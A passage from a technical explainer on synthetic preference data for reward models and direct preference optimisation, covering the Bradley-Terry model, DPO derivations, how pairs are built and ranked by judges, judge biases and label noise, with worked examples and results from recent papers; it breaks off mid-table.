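# Synthetic preference data for reward models and direct preference optimisation

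## What is a preference pair, and what does a model learn from one?

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the better one marked chosen and the other marked rejected. Much of post-training, the further training that turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant, relies on such comparisons. Developers use the pairs in two main ways. They can train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score higher. Or they can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In synthetic preference data, machines write the answers, decide which is better, or both.

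A preference pair for the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" might have the chosen answer "Its starch slowly recrystallises and the crumb turns firm; warming the loaf reverses some of this" and the rejected answer "It dries out, so keep it in the fridge." The rejected answer gives bad advice, because cold speeds up staling. But the pair records only which answer was preferred, not why, and the chosen answer is also longer and more technical. A model that learned to prefer longer answers would fit this pair as well as one that learned something about starch.

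People used to supply most of the orderings, and the most obvious reason machines took over is price. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic pair at one to two cents. The human figure is estimated from a 2022 project and covers only annotators' wages. The synthetic figure comes from token counts at commercial prices, and nearly all of it pays for judging, because the pipeline collects 32 model votes on every pair. For general helpfulness, $100 buys 76 human pairs or close to 10,000 synthetic ones. Human pairs never came out ahead at any budget tested for both sources, from $100 to $1,000. At $13,000, human pairs overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness in two of three model families, but in none on summarisation. The models were small (7 to 8 billion parameters), and another language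 model graded the results, which may favour data labelled by a language model.

Human annotation is also slow. Annotation for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cost less, at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair, but fewer than 20 annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, a million pairs would take more than six years. The project's automatic stage curated tens of millions of pairs, though its developers credit most of the performance gains to the few per cent that people had checked. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels later.

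### Scores and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models and DPO share an assumption about how comparisons arise, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every item has a hidden score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, a two-point lead 0.88 and a three-point lead 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The model is a simplification because it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, and it puts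 the preferences of people who disagree on a single scale.

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that reads its internal state at the end of the answer and outputs one number, the score. They then adjust the whole network to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

Reward-model loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded label. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is larger. This is logistic regression on score differences. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the data, because a second tends to cause overfitting.

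Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before preference training, trains a model to imitate given answers by raising the probability of each one. It uses no rejected answers. At best, the model reproduces the mix of answers in its training data.

### From scores to DPO

A reward model still leaves the language model itself unchanged. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a further stage adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood at the start of this stage, normally straight after SFT. The stage maximises

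average score − β × (divergence from the reference model)

where the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. For any one prompt, this problem has an exact solution:

π(y) = ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. So the ideal model is the reference model reweighted by score, and a smaller β means a harsher reweighting. The trouble is Z, a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute.

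Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round this by solving the same equation for the score:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. What remains of the score is a fact about the language model, namely how much likelier it makes an answer than the reference model does. Substituting this into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

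DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)])

Training starts with π equal to ref, so both logarithms are zero, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 on every pair. Each update then pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. A pair's weight in the update is large while the model orders the two answers wrongly and shrinks once it orders them correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

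The lower β is, the further the model must move from the reference model to predict a label with a given confidence. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the common range. At β = 0.1, predicting a label with 95% confidence requires the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's to be about six trillion times what it is under the reference model. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments that the model produces one at a time, so over a 200-token answer this factor is a rise of about 16% per token.

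The gain is always relative to the reference model, so a model can rank a pair correctly even if it gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the rejected one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states this formally. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model gives A 90% and B 10%, and the labels favour B three times out of four. At β = 1, a perfectly trained model gives B 25%. B's probability has risen, consistent with the labels, but A is still three times as likely.

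### What the score contains

The labels discussed so far could have come from somebody's taste. In much synthetic data, however, nobody compares the two answers, because one source writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. A model trained on these pairs still learns a score, and a short calculation shows what that score is.

Fix a prompt. Let w(y) be the probability that the chosen source writes answer y, and l(y) the probability that the rejected source does. Suppose the two sources write independently, and a pair of different answers, a and b, arrives with its labels missing. Either a came from the chosen source and b from the rejected one, which has probability w(a) × l(b), or it was the other way round, with probability w(b) × l(a). The chance that a is the chosen answer is therefore

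w(a) l(b) / [w(a) l(b) + w(b) l(a)]

Dividing top and bottom by l(a) l(b) and rewriting the result with the sigmoid gives

P(a is chosen) = σ(log[w(a)/l(a)] − log[w(b)/l(b)])

This is the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with log[w(y)/l(y)] as the score. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, carry out the same steps for the case where the chosen answers come from the reference model. A reward model with enough such pairs learns this log-ratio, up to a constant. DPO has to fit the same score with its own expression, β log[π(y)/ref(y)], and setting the two equal (again up to a constant) and solving for π yields

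π(y) ∝ ref(y) × (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In words: the DPO optimum is the reference distribution, multiplied by the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution, raised to the power 1/β. Pan and colleagues prove this by another route, differentiating the loss with respect to the probability of each answer and checking that the derivative vanishes at this point. Their theorem does not rest on anyone's preferences obeying Bradley and Terry. The way of sampling the pairs is enough.

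It does rest on independence. Two models that each answer the prompt separately satisfy it. A judge that sorts two answers into better and worse does not, because once the chosen answer turns out to be poor, the rejected one is probably poorer still. An editor that builds the second answer out of the first violates it outright. A more general relation survives in those cases, which Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, derive pair by pair:

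π(a)/π(b) = (ref(a)/ref(b)) × (odds that the data rank a over b)^(1/β)

This requires only that the odds for different pairs fit one scale of scores. When the sources are independent, the odds equal a's w/l ratio divided by b's, and the two formulas agree.

Both also describe an ideal endpoint, for a model flexible enough to fit any function and data that cover every answer. Real answers run to hundreds of words and almost never occur twice, so no model can estimate w/l separately for each one and must rely on features that many answers share, such as vocabulary, length or layout. Kim and colleagues add that limited capacity and imperfect optimisation usually keep training short of the optimum. The ratio is best taken as the direction in which the data move the model.

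### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Chosen source, w | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Rejected source, l | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ratio w/l | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| DPO optimum, β = 1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| DPO optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.93 |

For β = 1, we multiply each reference probability by its ratio, which gives 0.167, 0.3 and 1.0, then divide each result by their sum, 1.467. For β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so we square the ratios first.

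Answer 3 ends at 0.68, whereas SFT on the chosen answers would stop at 0.50, its share of the chosen data. DPO goes further because it extrapolates from the contrast between the two sources. The chosen source writes answer 3 five times as often as the rejected source does, and DPO applies that factor to the reference model's probability. Answer 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.11 even though it makes up a fifth of the chosen data. Answer 2 is equally common on both sides, so the data contain no evidence for or against it, but it still falls from 0.30 to 0.20 because the probabilities must add up to 1. At β = 0.1, a usual setting, the optimum would leave answers 1 and 2 with a combined probability of less than one in six million. No sensible training run goes that far, so in practice the result depends heavily on stopping early.

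If the chosen and rejected answers come from identical sources, every ratio is 1 and the model doesn't change. If the rejected answers come from the reference model and β = 1, the reference terms cancel and the optimum is exactly w, as Pan and colleagues point out. Many developers run SFT on the chosen answers and then use the result as the reference model, as Banerjee and colleagues did for every dataset they tested. The reference model then resembles w before DPO starts, so in the example above answer 3 would finish at 0.87 rather than 0.68, even with β = 1.

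Won and colleagues use the formula in reverse, starting from a target distribution and working out where the rejected answers should come from. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the ideal distribution of rejected answers is proportional to ref(y) × (ref(y)/target(y))^β, which overproduces answers that are less likely under the target than under the reference model. Sampling from this distribution requires knowing the target, and anyone who knew the target would have little need for the pairs.

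The formula has no term for quality. Suppose the three answers state the same facts, but answer 1 is a plain paragraph, answer 2 is two short paragraphs and answer 3 is a bulleted list. If the model that writes the chosen answers uses bullets half the time and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them a tenth of the time, every number in the table stays the same, and DPO produces a model that writes bulleted lists 68% or 93% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs would predict that the list beats the plain paragraph with probability 0.94. The arithmetic would also be the same if answer 3 were the only correct answer. Whether a model learns something useful from synthetic pairs therefore depends on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones, which the people who build the pairs determine, often unintentionally.

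### The choices behind every pair

They decide it at three points. The first is the choice of prompts, which may come from real users or from a model. Banerjee and colleagues, for instance, had a language model write the user's side of each conversation as a randomly chosen persona.

Answers in a preference pair are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from any other model. Rafailov and colleagues outlined a procedure that samples both answers from the reference model, so the answers are on-policy when training starts and become slightly more off-policy with each update. Banerjee and colleagues used one 8-billion-parameter model to generate all the answers and trained three other models on them, so all the answers were off-policy.

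Then something has to set the order, and there are four ways of doing it.

A **judge**, which can be a language model or a reward model, scores or compares finished answers, and the one it prefers becomes the chosen answer. The ratio then reflects the judge's preferences, including its mistakes. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RMBoost* that many of these mistakes occur when a judge has to weigh several qualities at once, such as relevance and completeness.

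**Authorship.** This method fixes which answer is preferred before either is written. A stronger model writes the chosen answer and a weaker one the rejected answer, or one model writes both, prompted for good behaviour in one and bad behaviour in the other. This method fits the independence assumption best, but the pairs reflect every difference between the two sources, including the use of bulleted lists as well as factual accuracy.

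A model **edits** one answer to make the other. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a language model receives a short summary and an instruction to make its coverage and accuracy worse. The original becomes the chosen answer and the worsened copy the rejected one. Whatever the model leaves unchanged is the same in both answers and cancels out, but its edits can also introduce its own habits of phrasing.

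A **rule** is a fixed procedure for choosing the preferred answer. Often it is a checker, a program that tests answers against a known result, a test suite or a stated constraint such as a word limit. An answer that passes can then be paired with one that fails. The label is only as reliable as the test. For example, a checker that looks only at the total of a sum will pass an answer with the right total and a muddled explanation.

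## How are pairs made by sampling several answers and ranking them?

A developer has one or more models answer the same prompt several times, scores the answers with a judge, and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. This method suits prompts for which nobody knows in advance which answer will be better.

Developers first collect prompts. Many reuse those from the SFT stage, and some have a model write new ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how a language model listed broad topics, split them into subtopics, wrote questions about each, and then made the questions more specific because the first drafts were very short. NVIDIA also took prompts from real chat logs. When the same model answered both kinds, its answers to the synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, which suggests that those prompts were easier. Easy prompts are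 less useful for ranking because every answer to them may be good.

Next, models generate the answers. If every answer comes from the model being trained, any habit that doesn't affect the judge's ranking appears about equally often in chosen and rejected answers, so it cancels out. Using several different models gives more variety, but if the judge usually ranks one model first, that model's habits become more common among the chosen answers, including habits that had nothing to do with its ranking. NVIDIA used both approaches. It drew answers from a random mix of intermediate versions of its own models, and it made harder comparisons from repeated samples of the best one.

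The judge then either scores each answer separately or compares answers two at a time. Four answers need four calls if the judge scores them separately, six if it compares every pair, and twelve if it sees every pair in both orders. For sixteen answers the figures are 16, 120 and 240. Comparisons don't require the judge to apply the same scale to every answer, but separate scores show how far apart two answers are.

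Finally, the developer decides which answers to pair and which pairs to discard. Developers commonly discard a pair if even the better answer is poor, if the two scores are nearly equal, or if one answer is much longer than the other.

### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a model answers "Why does bread go stale?" four times, and a reward model scores the results.

| Answer | Content | Score | Length in tokens |
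|---|---|---|---|
| A | Explains the starch and how to reverse staling | 3.1 | 220 |
| B | Explains the starch only | 2.4 | 160 |
| C | Mentions starch but mostly blames moisture | 1.2 | 180 |
| D | Blames drying and recommends the fridge | −0.3 | 120 |

The best-versus-worst method pairs the highest-scoring answer, A, as the chosen answer with the lowest, D, as the rejected one. The best-versus-random method also chooses A but draws the rejected answer at random from the other three, so a third of the time it prefers A over B. Those two scores differ by only 0.7, which gives A a 67% chance of being better under the Bradley-Terry model.

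*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes every possible pair of sampled answers, passes the difference between their scores through a sigmoid, and keeps the pair if the result exceeds a threshold.

| Pair | Gap | σ(gap) | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.67 | drop | drop | drop |
| B over C | 1.2 | 0.77 | drop | drop | drop |
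| C over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | keep | drop | drop |
| A over C | 1.9 | 0.87 | keep | keep | drop |
| B over D | 2.7 | 0.94 | keep | keep | keep |
| A over D | 3.4 | 0.97 | keep | keep | keep |

A threshold of 0.85 corresponds to a gap of about 1.73 and yields three pairs. B is chosen in one of them, although it isn't the best answer, and D is rejected in two. This rule can produce many pairs from a prompt whose answers have widely spread scores, but none from a prompt whose answers have similar scores.

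A length filter also changes which pairs remain. If the developer drops every pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, the filter removes A over D, because A is 1.83 times as long as D. The threshold rule still yields A over C and B over D, but best-versus-worst loses its only pair, so the prompt disappears from its data.

Khaki and colleagues compared these rules on Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. They sampled 16 answers to each of 10,300 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt, and their thresholds kept 1% to 5% of those pairs. They tested the trained models on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4. AlpacaEval gives a win rate against an older OpenAI model, and MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10.

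| Training data | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 60.2% | 5.12 |
| The dataset's original pairs | 10,300 | 65.3% | 5.26 |
| Best-versus-random | 10,300 | 70.0% | 5.07 |
| Best-versus-worst | 10,300 | 72.5% | 5.34 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 12,795 | 73.8% | 5.44 |
| Threshold 0.85 | 32,640 | 74.2% | 5.49 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 63,938 | 79.7% | 5.36 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference between best-versus-worst and best-versus-random on AlpacaEval could be due to chance. The seven-point lead of best-versus-worst over the original pairs is more informative, since both used the same number of pairs. Khaki and colleagues attribute this lead to using pairs in which the model being trained wrote both answers. The rejected answers also seem to matter, because supervised fine-tuning on the top-scoring answers alone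 left the win rate at 60.2%, although it did help on a second set of prompts.

No single threshold worked best on every set. On the second set, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. A threshold also doesn't carry over from one judge to another. At 0.85, a reward model trained on a broad mix of comparisons kept 33,755 pairs, while one trained on a narrower set kept 11,458 because its scores were closer together.

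Once a pair has passed the filter, plain DPO ignores how far apart its two scores are. If a judge always orders the same two answers the same way, the odds in Kim and colleagues' formula are infinite, whether the scores differ by a tenth of a point or by five. NVIDIA found that DPO could make a model unlearn good answers that had narrowly lost. Its remedy, reward-aware preference optimisation, trains the model to reproduce the reward model's gap in scores. The target would be 67% confidence for A over B, instead of certainty, and 97% for A over D. In the first round with this loss, accuracy on a test of following exact instructions rose from 61.7% to 78.2%. That round also used 300,000 pairs, compared with 160,000 in the DPO stage, so the new loss may not explain the whole gain.

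### From human labels to AI feedback

Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI established the idea of replacing human comparisons with a model's. A language model read two answers and a written principle, then picked the answer that better fitted the principle. Anthropic used these choices only for harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, applied AI feedback to general helpfulness at scale. It contains four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of models and scored by GPT-4 on several qualities, including truthfulness and instruction following. Other developers turned the scores into pairs for DPO. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI built on this design in Tülu 3, an openly documented post-training recipe. Tülu 3 used GPT-4o as the judge, included answers from the model being trained, and paired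 the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The institute's later Olmo 3 uses judged pairs for only part of its preference data.

### Choosing and checking the judge

A language model's choice between two answers can depend on which comes first. NVIDIA therefore ran its judge on every pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if the same answer won both times. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes running the judge three times with the positions rotated and taking the majority verdict. If a judge always picks the first answer, NVIDIA's rule discards every pair, but the majority rule keeps them, because one answer comes first in two of the three passes and wins by two votes to one. Neither rule filters out a bias towards longer answers, because a judge with that bias will pick the longer answer in either order.

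To catch that kind of error, developers need pairs for which they already know the better answer. NVIDIA used RewardBench, a public collection of such pairs, and focused on its Chat-Hard category, where the two answers are difficult to tell apart. NVIDIA's reward model ordered 87% of these pairs correctly, compared with 54% for its language-model judge, which was barely better than guessing. NVIDIA switched to the reward model for later rounds of data.

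NVIDIA doesn't name the language model judge that scored 54% on Chat-Hard, and other language models in the same report scored higher: 60% for Claude 3 Opus, 70% for GPT-4o and 81% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. So the comparison doesn't show that reward models beat language models in general. On the ordinary chat category, these models and NVIDIA's reward model all scored between 92% and 97%. A judge can therefore score well on easy pairs and still be unreliable on close ones, which are common when all the answers come from one model.

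NVIDIA trained its reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples, so the synthetic rankings still depended on human judgement. The model predicts separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum of these gives the overall score. NVIDIA found this design better than ordinary pairwise training at distinguishing helpfulness from length.

Newer judges still make many mistakes. *Towards Spec Learning* tested GLM-5.1, a large Chinese language model, on pairs with known answers. The model agreed with the labels on 70% of 20 mathematics pairs, 60% of 20 truthfulness pairs and 65% of 40 pairs from a question-and-answer site. The paper calls all three results clearly above chance, but random guessing would get at least 12 of 20 right about a quarter of the time. A closed frontier model scored 80% on the truthfulness pairs and 50% on mathematics.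 With 20 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of ten percentage points; 400 pairs would reduce it to 2.3. To find out whether a judge is good enough, developers need a few hundred checked pairs in each subject.

A judge's internal activity may also contain more information than its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports tests of 50 judges on eight benchmarks. On all eight, probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, identified the better answer more accurately than the judge's stated verdict did. Accuracy rose further as the researchers let the system abstain on more pairs. Losing those pairs matters little when prompts are plentiful, but abstaining tilts the data towards easy comparisons.

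*Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples five answers from the model being trained, and GPT-4o ranks them using a web search and a separate reward model's scores. The system pairs the best answer with the worst, and GPT-4o rates the pair. If the rating is too low, the system revises the prompts and tries again. Because GPT-4o both ranks the answers and rates the pair, a mistake it makes consistently could pass both stages.

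Choosing the extremes also magnifies a judge's random errors. Suppose four answers are equally good and the judge's scores are normally distributed around their true value with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then exceed the lowest by about two points on average, or by about three and a half with sixteen answers. A minimum gap of two points would let many of these meaningless pairs through. Averaging several scores for each answer would reduce the problem, as the 32 votes per pair in Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline do for comparisons. Neither method reduces a bias that all the scores or votes share.

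### Recipes in use in 2026

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how its team made preference pairs for two Japanese language models. Each model answered each prompt four times, and most of the prompts were reused from its SFT data. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then scored the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and kept the pair only if the better answer scored above 6 and led by at least two points. They also dropped pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. For prompts about safety, the scale ran from 1 to 5 and the limits were looser. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

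The project excludes models whose terms restrict training on their output, so it chose gpt-oss-120b as the judge. But gpt-oss-120b had also written most of the reasoning and answers in the SFT data, so the models had learned to imitate the judge before it ranked their work. The length filter could also miss a bias towards longer answers, because a judge could favour an answer 1.4 times as long in every pair and still satisfy the filter.

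The filters also affect which prompts are kept. One mathematics source supplied 5,000 pairs for the smaller model when the model reasoned briefly, but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Liu and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that longer reasoning made all four answers correct more often, which left no gap between their scores. The filters also remove prompts on which every answer is poor, since the best answer must score above 6. The remaining prompts are mostly ones that the model gets right some of the time.

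Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, used ranking to restore general abilities that earlier training had weakened. Their model, from the information company Thomson Reuters, started from an open-weight Qwen model. Several other open-weight models each wrote one answer to every prompt. A language-model judge compared the answers in pairs, using subject-specific criteria and the dataset's original answer as a reference, and the answers were ranked by how many comparisons they won. None of the answers came from a model in the judge's own family, to guard against the judge favouring related models.

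The top-ranked answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer was the runner-up, unless the model being trained had come third or lower, in which case its own answer was used instead. In the bread example, this gives A over B unless the model being trained wrote C or D. A score-gap threshold would discard A over B first. LLM-jp-4's recipe takes the opposite approach and would select the pair with the widest gap available.

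Some developers rank sampled answers only for certain tasks. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, trained on more than 100,000 preference pairs. For writing prompts, which can have many good answers, the developers sampled answers and ranked them with an in-house reward model. People built and labelled the pairs for following instructions. In the company's own tests, DPO improved writing and open-ended answers and left knowledge and reasoning almost unchanged. This is roughly what one would expect, because DPO mostly teaches a model which of its existing answers to prefer.

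### What wrong labels do to DPO

In theory, DPO tolerates random mistakes rather well. Suppose answer A is better than B, but each label has a probability η of being wrong. The odds that a label favours A are (1 − η)/η, which is 19 to 1 at a 5% error rate, 4 to 1 at 20% and 2.3 to 1 at 30%. The errors weaken the preference but reverse it only if more than half the labels are wrong.

Wrong labels do more harm in actual training, because the model sees most pairs only once or twice and DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Suppose the model prefers A by three points on DPO's score. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.05, and a mislabelled one 0.95. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, their combined weight is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, against 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the correct labels. The lead shrinks until the two totals are equal, at about 1.4 points.

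Judges' mistakes are rarely purely random. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers four times out of five, a model trained on its choices will learn to prefer longer answers. More data from the same judge will only make the model learn this preference more precisely.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) simulated random labelling errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of pairs. It compared several variants of DPO designed to withstand wrong labels, including its own. The PLC-DPO method starts with ordinary DPO, then checks the labels against the preferences the model has learned so far. If the model strongly favours the rejected answer, the method trains mostly on the reversed pair. If the model has no clear preference, the method discourages a strong preference for either answer.

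The table gives each variant's win rate against a model trained with plain DPO on the unswapped labels, so 50% means equal quality. The models have 1.5 billion parameters, and a reward model graded their answers to 80 prompts.

| Method | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| γ-PO | 52% | 49% | 44% | 31% |
| Dr.DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
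| RE-PO | 47% | 48% | 41% | 39% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

Small differences in win rate mean little here because results vary between random seeds. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO on clean data with three seeds and compared the results with one fixed run. On the same 80 prompts, the win rate averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of eight points. Swapping up to 10% of the labels did no clear damage to the first four methods, but their decline at 30% is too large to attribute to chance. ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs during training, and PLC-DPO showed no such decline.

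The table doesn't include plain DPO trained on swapped labels, but another experiment compared it with PLC-DPO, using a 7-billion-parameter model and two other datasets. The two methods performed about equally on the original labels. With 30% of labels swapped, PLC-DPO won 72% of comparisons on one dataset and 70% on the other. PLC-DPO's win rate against plain DPO also rose, from 58% to 69%, when Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored answers in random order. This supports filtering out pairs with small score gaps, at least for plain DPO.

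Real datasets may well contain this much noise. An independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Either the reward model or the model that labelled the pairs could be wrong, and some pairs have no better answer, so this figure is not an error rate.

Random swaps only partly resemble a judge's mistakes, which tend to fall on close pairs. Reversing a close pair should do less harm, since the two answers are almost equally good, but the mistake is also harder to find. When Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of labels at random, their method rated a swapped pair as more suspicious than an untouched one 73% of the time. When they swapped only pairs they classed as hard, the figure was 49% with 20% of labels swapped and 29% with 5% swapped. Natural errors among the untouched pairs make this measure less precise, but a model's own preferences seem to be a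 poor guide to the mistakes a judge is most likely to make.

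## Can the order be known in advance from which model or prompt wrote each answer?

The order can be known in advance, on average, if one source reliably writes better answers than another. The developer can then label each pair by which source wrote each answer, without a judge. Some labels will be wrong, because the weaker source sometimes writes the better answer. How well the method works depends on how often that happens and on what differs between the sources besides quality.

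Two early projects tested the idea with models of different strengths. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) assumed that answers improve with the size of the model and with the number and quality of the examples in its prompt. GPT-4's comparisons supported the assumption about size, but a 7-billion-parameter model with a well-designed prompt beat a 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary one. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) used models that differed more in strength, with win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4 over InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and 83.5% for GPT-4 over ChatGPT. DPO on the GPT-4-over-InstructGPT pairs improved Orca, a strong instruction-following model, more than further SFT on GPT-4's answers did.

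### Contrasting prompts for one model

Both answers can also come from the same model, given two different prompts. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) added a short description in brackets where the assistant's reply begins, asking for a harmless reply in one version of the prompt and a harmful reply in the other. An untuned LLaMA model from Meta answered both versions, and the answer to the "harmless" prompt became the chosen one.

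Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing such prompts. The prompts should differ as much as possible in the quality the developer wants, and as little as possible in everything else, including their wording. The second rule matters because side effects of the changed word don't cancel out the way the model's habits under both prompts do. If "harmful" makes the answers shorter, the trained model will also learn from the difference in length.

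The main comparison was with AI-labelled pairs. The same LLaMA model wrote two answers to one unmodified prompt and then judged them. Such answers are often about equally good, so the judge's label can be nearly random. In one example, both answers helped the user to damage somebody's reputation, but the judge still gave one a 58% chance of being better. Contrasting prompts produce answers that differ more in quality and are easier to label correctly, but they yield fewer close comparisons.

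Each method supplied pairs for a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Human annotators compared the resulting models on 200 examples per task, using a scale on which the two scores add up to nine. With data from a 7-billion-parameter model, contrasting prompts won by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With data from a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness.

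Yang and colleagues also had the judge relabel the answers from the contrasting prompts, which isolates the effect of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on these answers with their original labels.

| Task | Against AI-labelled pairs, 7B data | Against AI-labelled pairs, 30B data | Against relabelled answers, 7B data | Against relabelled answers, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
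| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 35.9% | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The smaller model could write a good and a bad answer on request, but it was poor at telling them apart. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, judged answers well enough to remove most of the advantage of contrasting prompts. On story outlines, GPT-4 preferred the judge's labels while human annotators slightly favoured contrasting prompts, so the evidence at this size is mixed.

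The reward models were less accurate than these win rates might suggest. On 2,000 harmlessness comparisons labelled by people, the reward model trained on pairs that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote from contrasting prompts agreed with the human label 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. The one trained on AI-labelled pairs agreed 35.6% of the time.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, avoided using a judge for a similar reason. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored its own answers out of five, it gave about 80% of them a four. They instead asked a model for an answer worth ten out of ten, and then for one worth a lower score. They raised the lower score from 3 in the first round of training to 5 in the second and 7 in the third, according to the results tables, though the description of the method gives 9 for the last round. Raising it narrows the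 quality gap between the two answers as the model improves.

On AlpacaEval 2, a version of the benchmark that corrects for answer length, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. It finished at 23.7% when the lower score was fixed at 3, and at 19.7% when the model judged its own answers. All of these models had already been trained on existing preference data or instructions.

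The prompts also left traces in the answers. When Xu and colleagues used the ten-out-of-ten prompt directly, the model began some answers by announcing a "10-score answer". They used a text filter to remove these answers from the training data. Without the filter, the phrase would have been common in the chosen answers and absent from the rejected ones, and DPO would have trained the model to produce it.

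### A larger model over its smaller sibling

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it already writes. If so, SFT on the chosen answer would have no effect or make the model worse, while preference training would make the model's answers better than the chosen one.

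Geng and colleagues first tested this with the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. When asked to include some, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. They trained it on answers that had fewer than that.

| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
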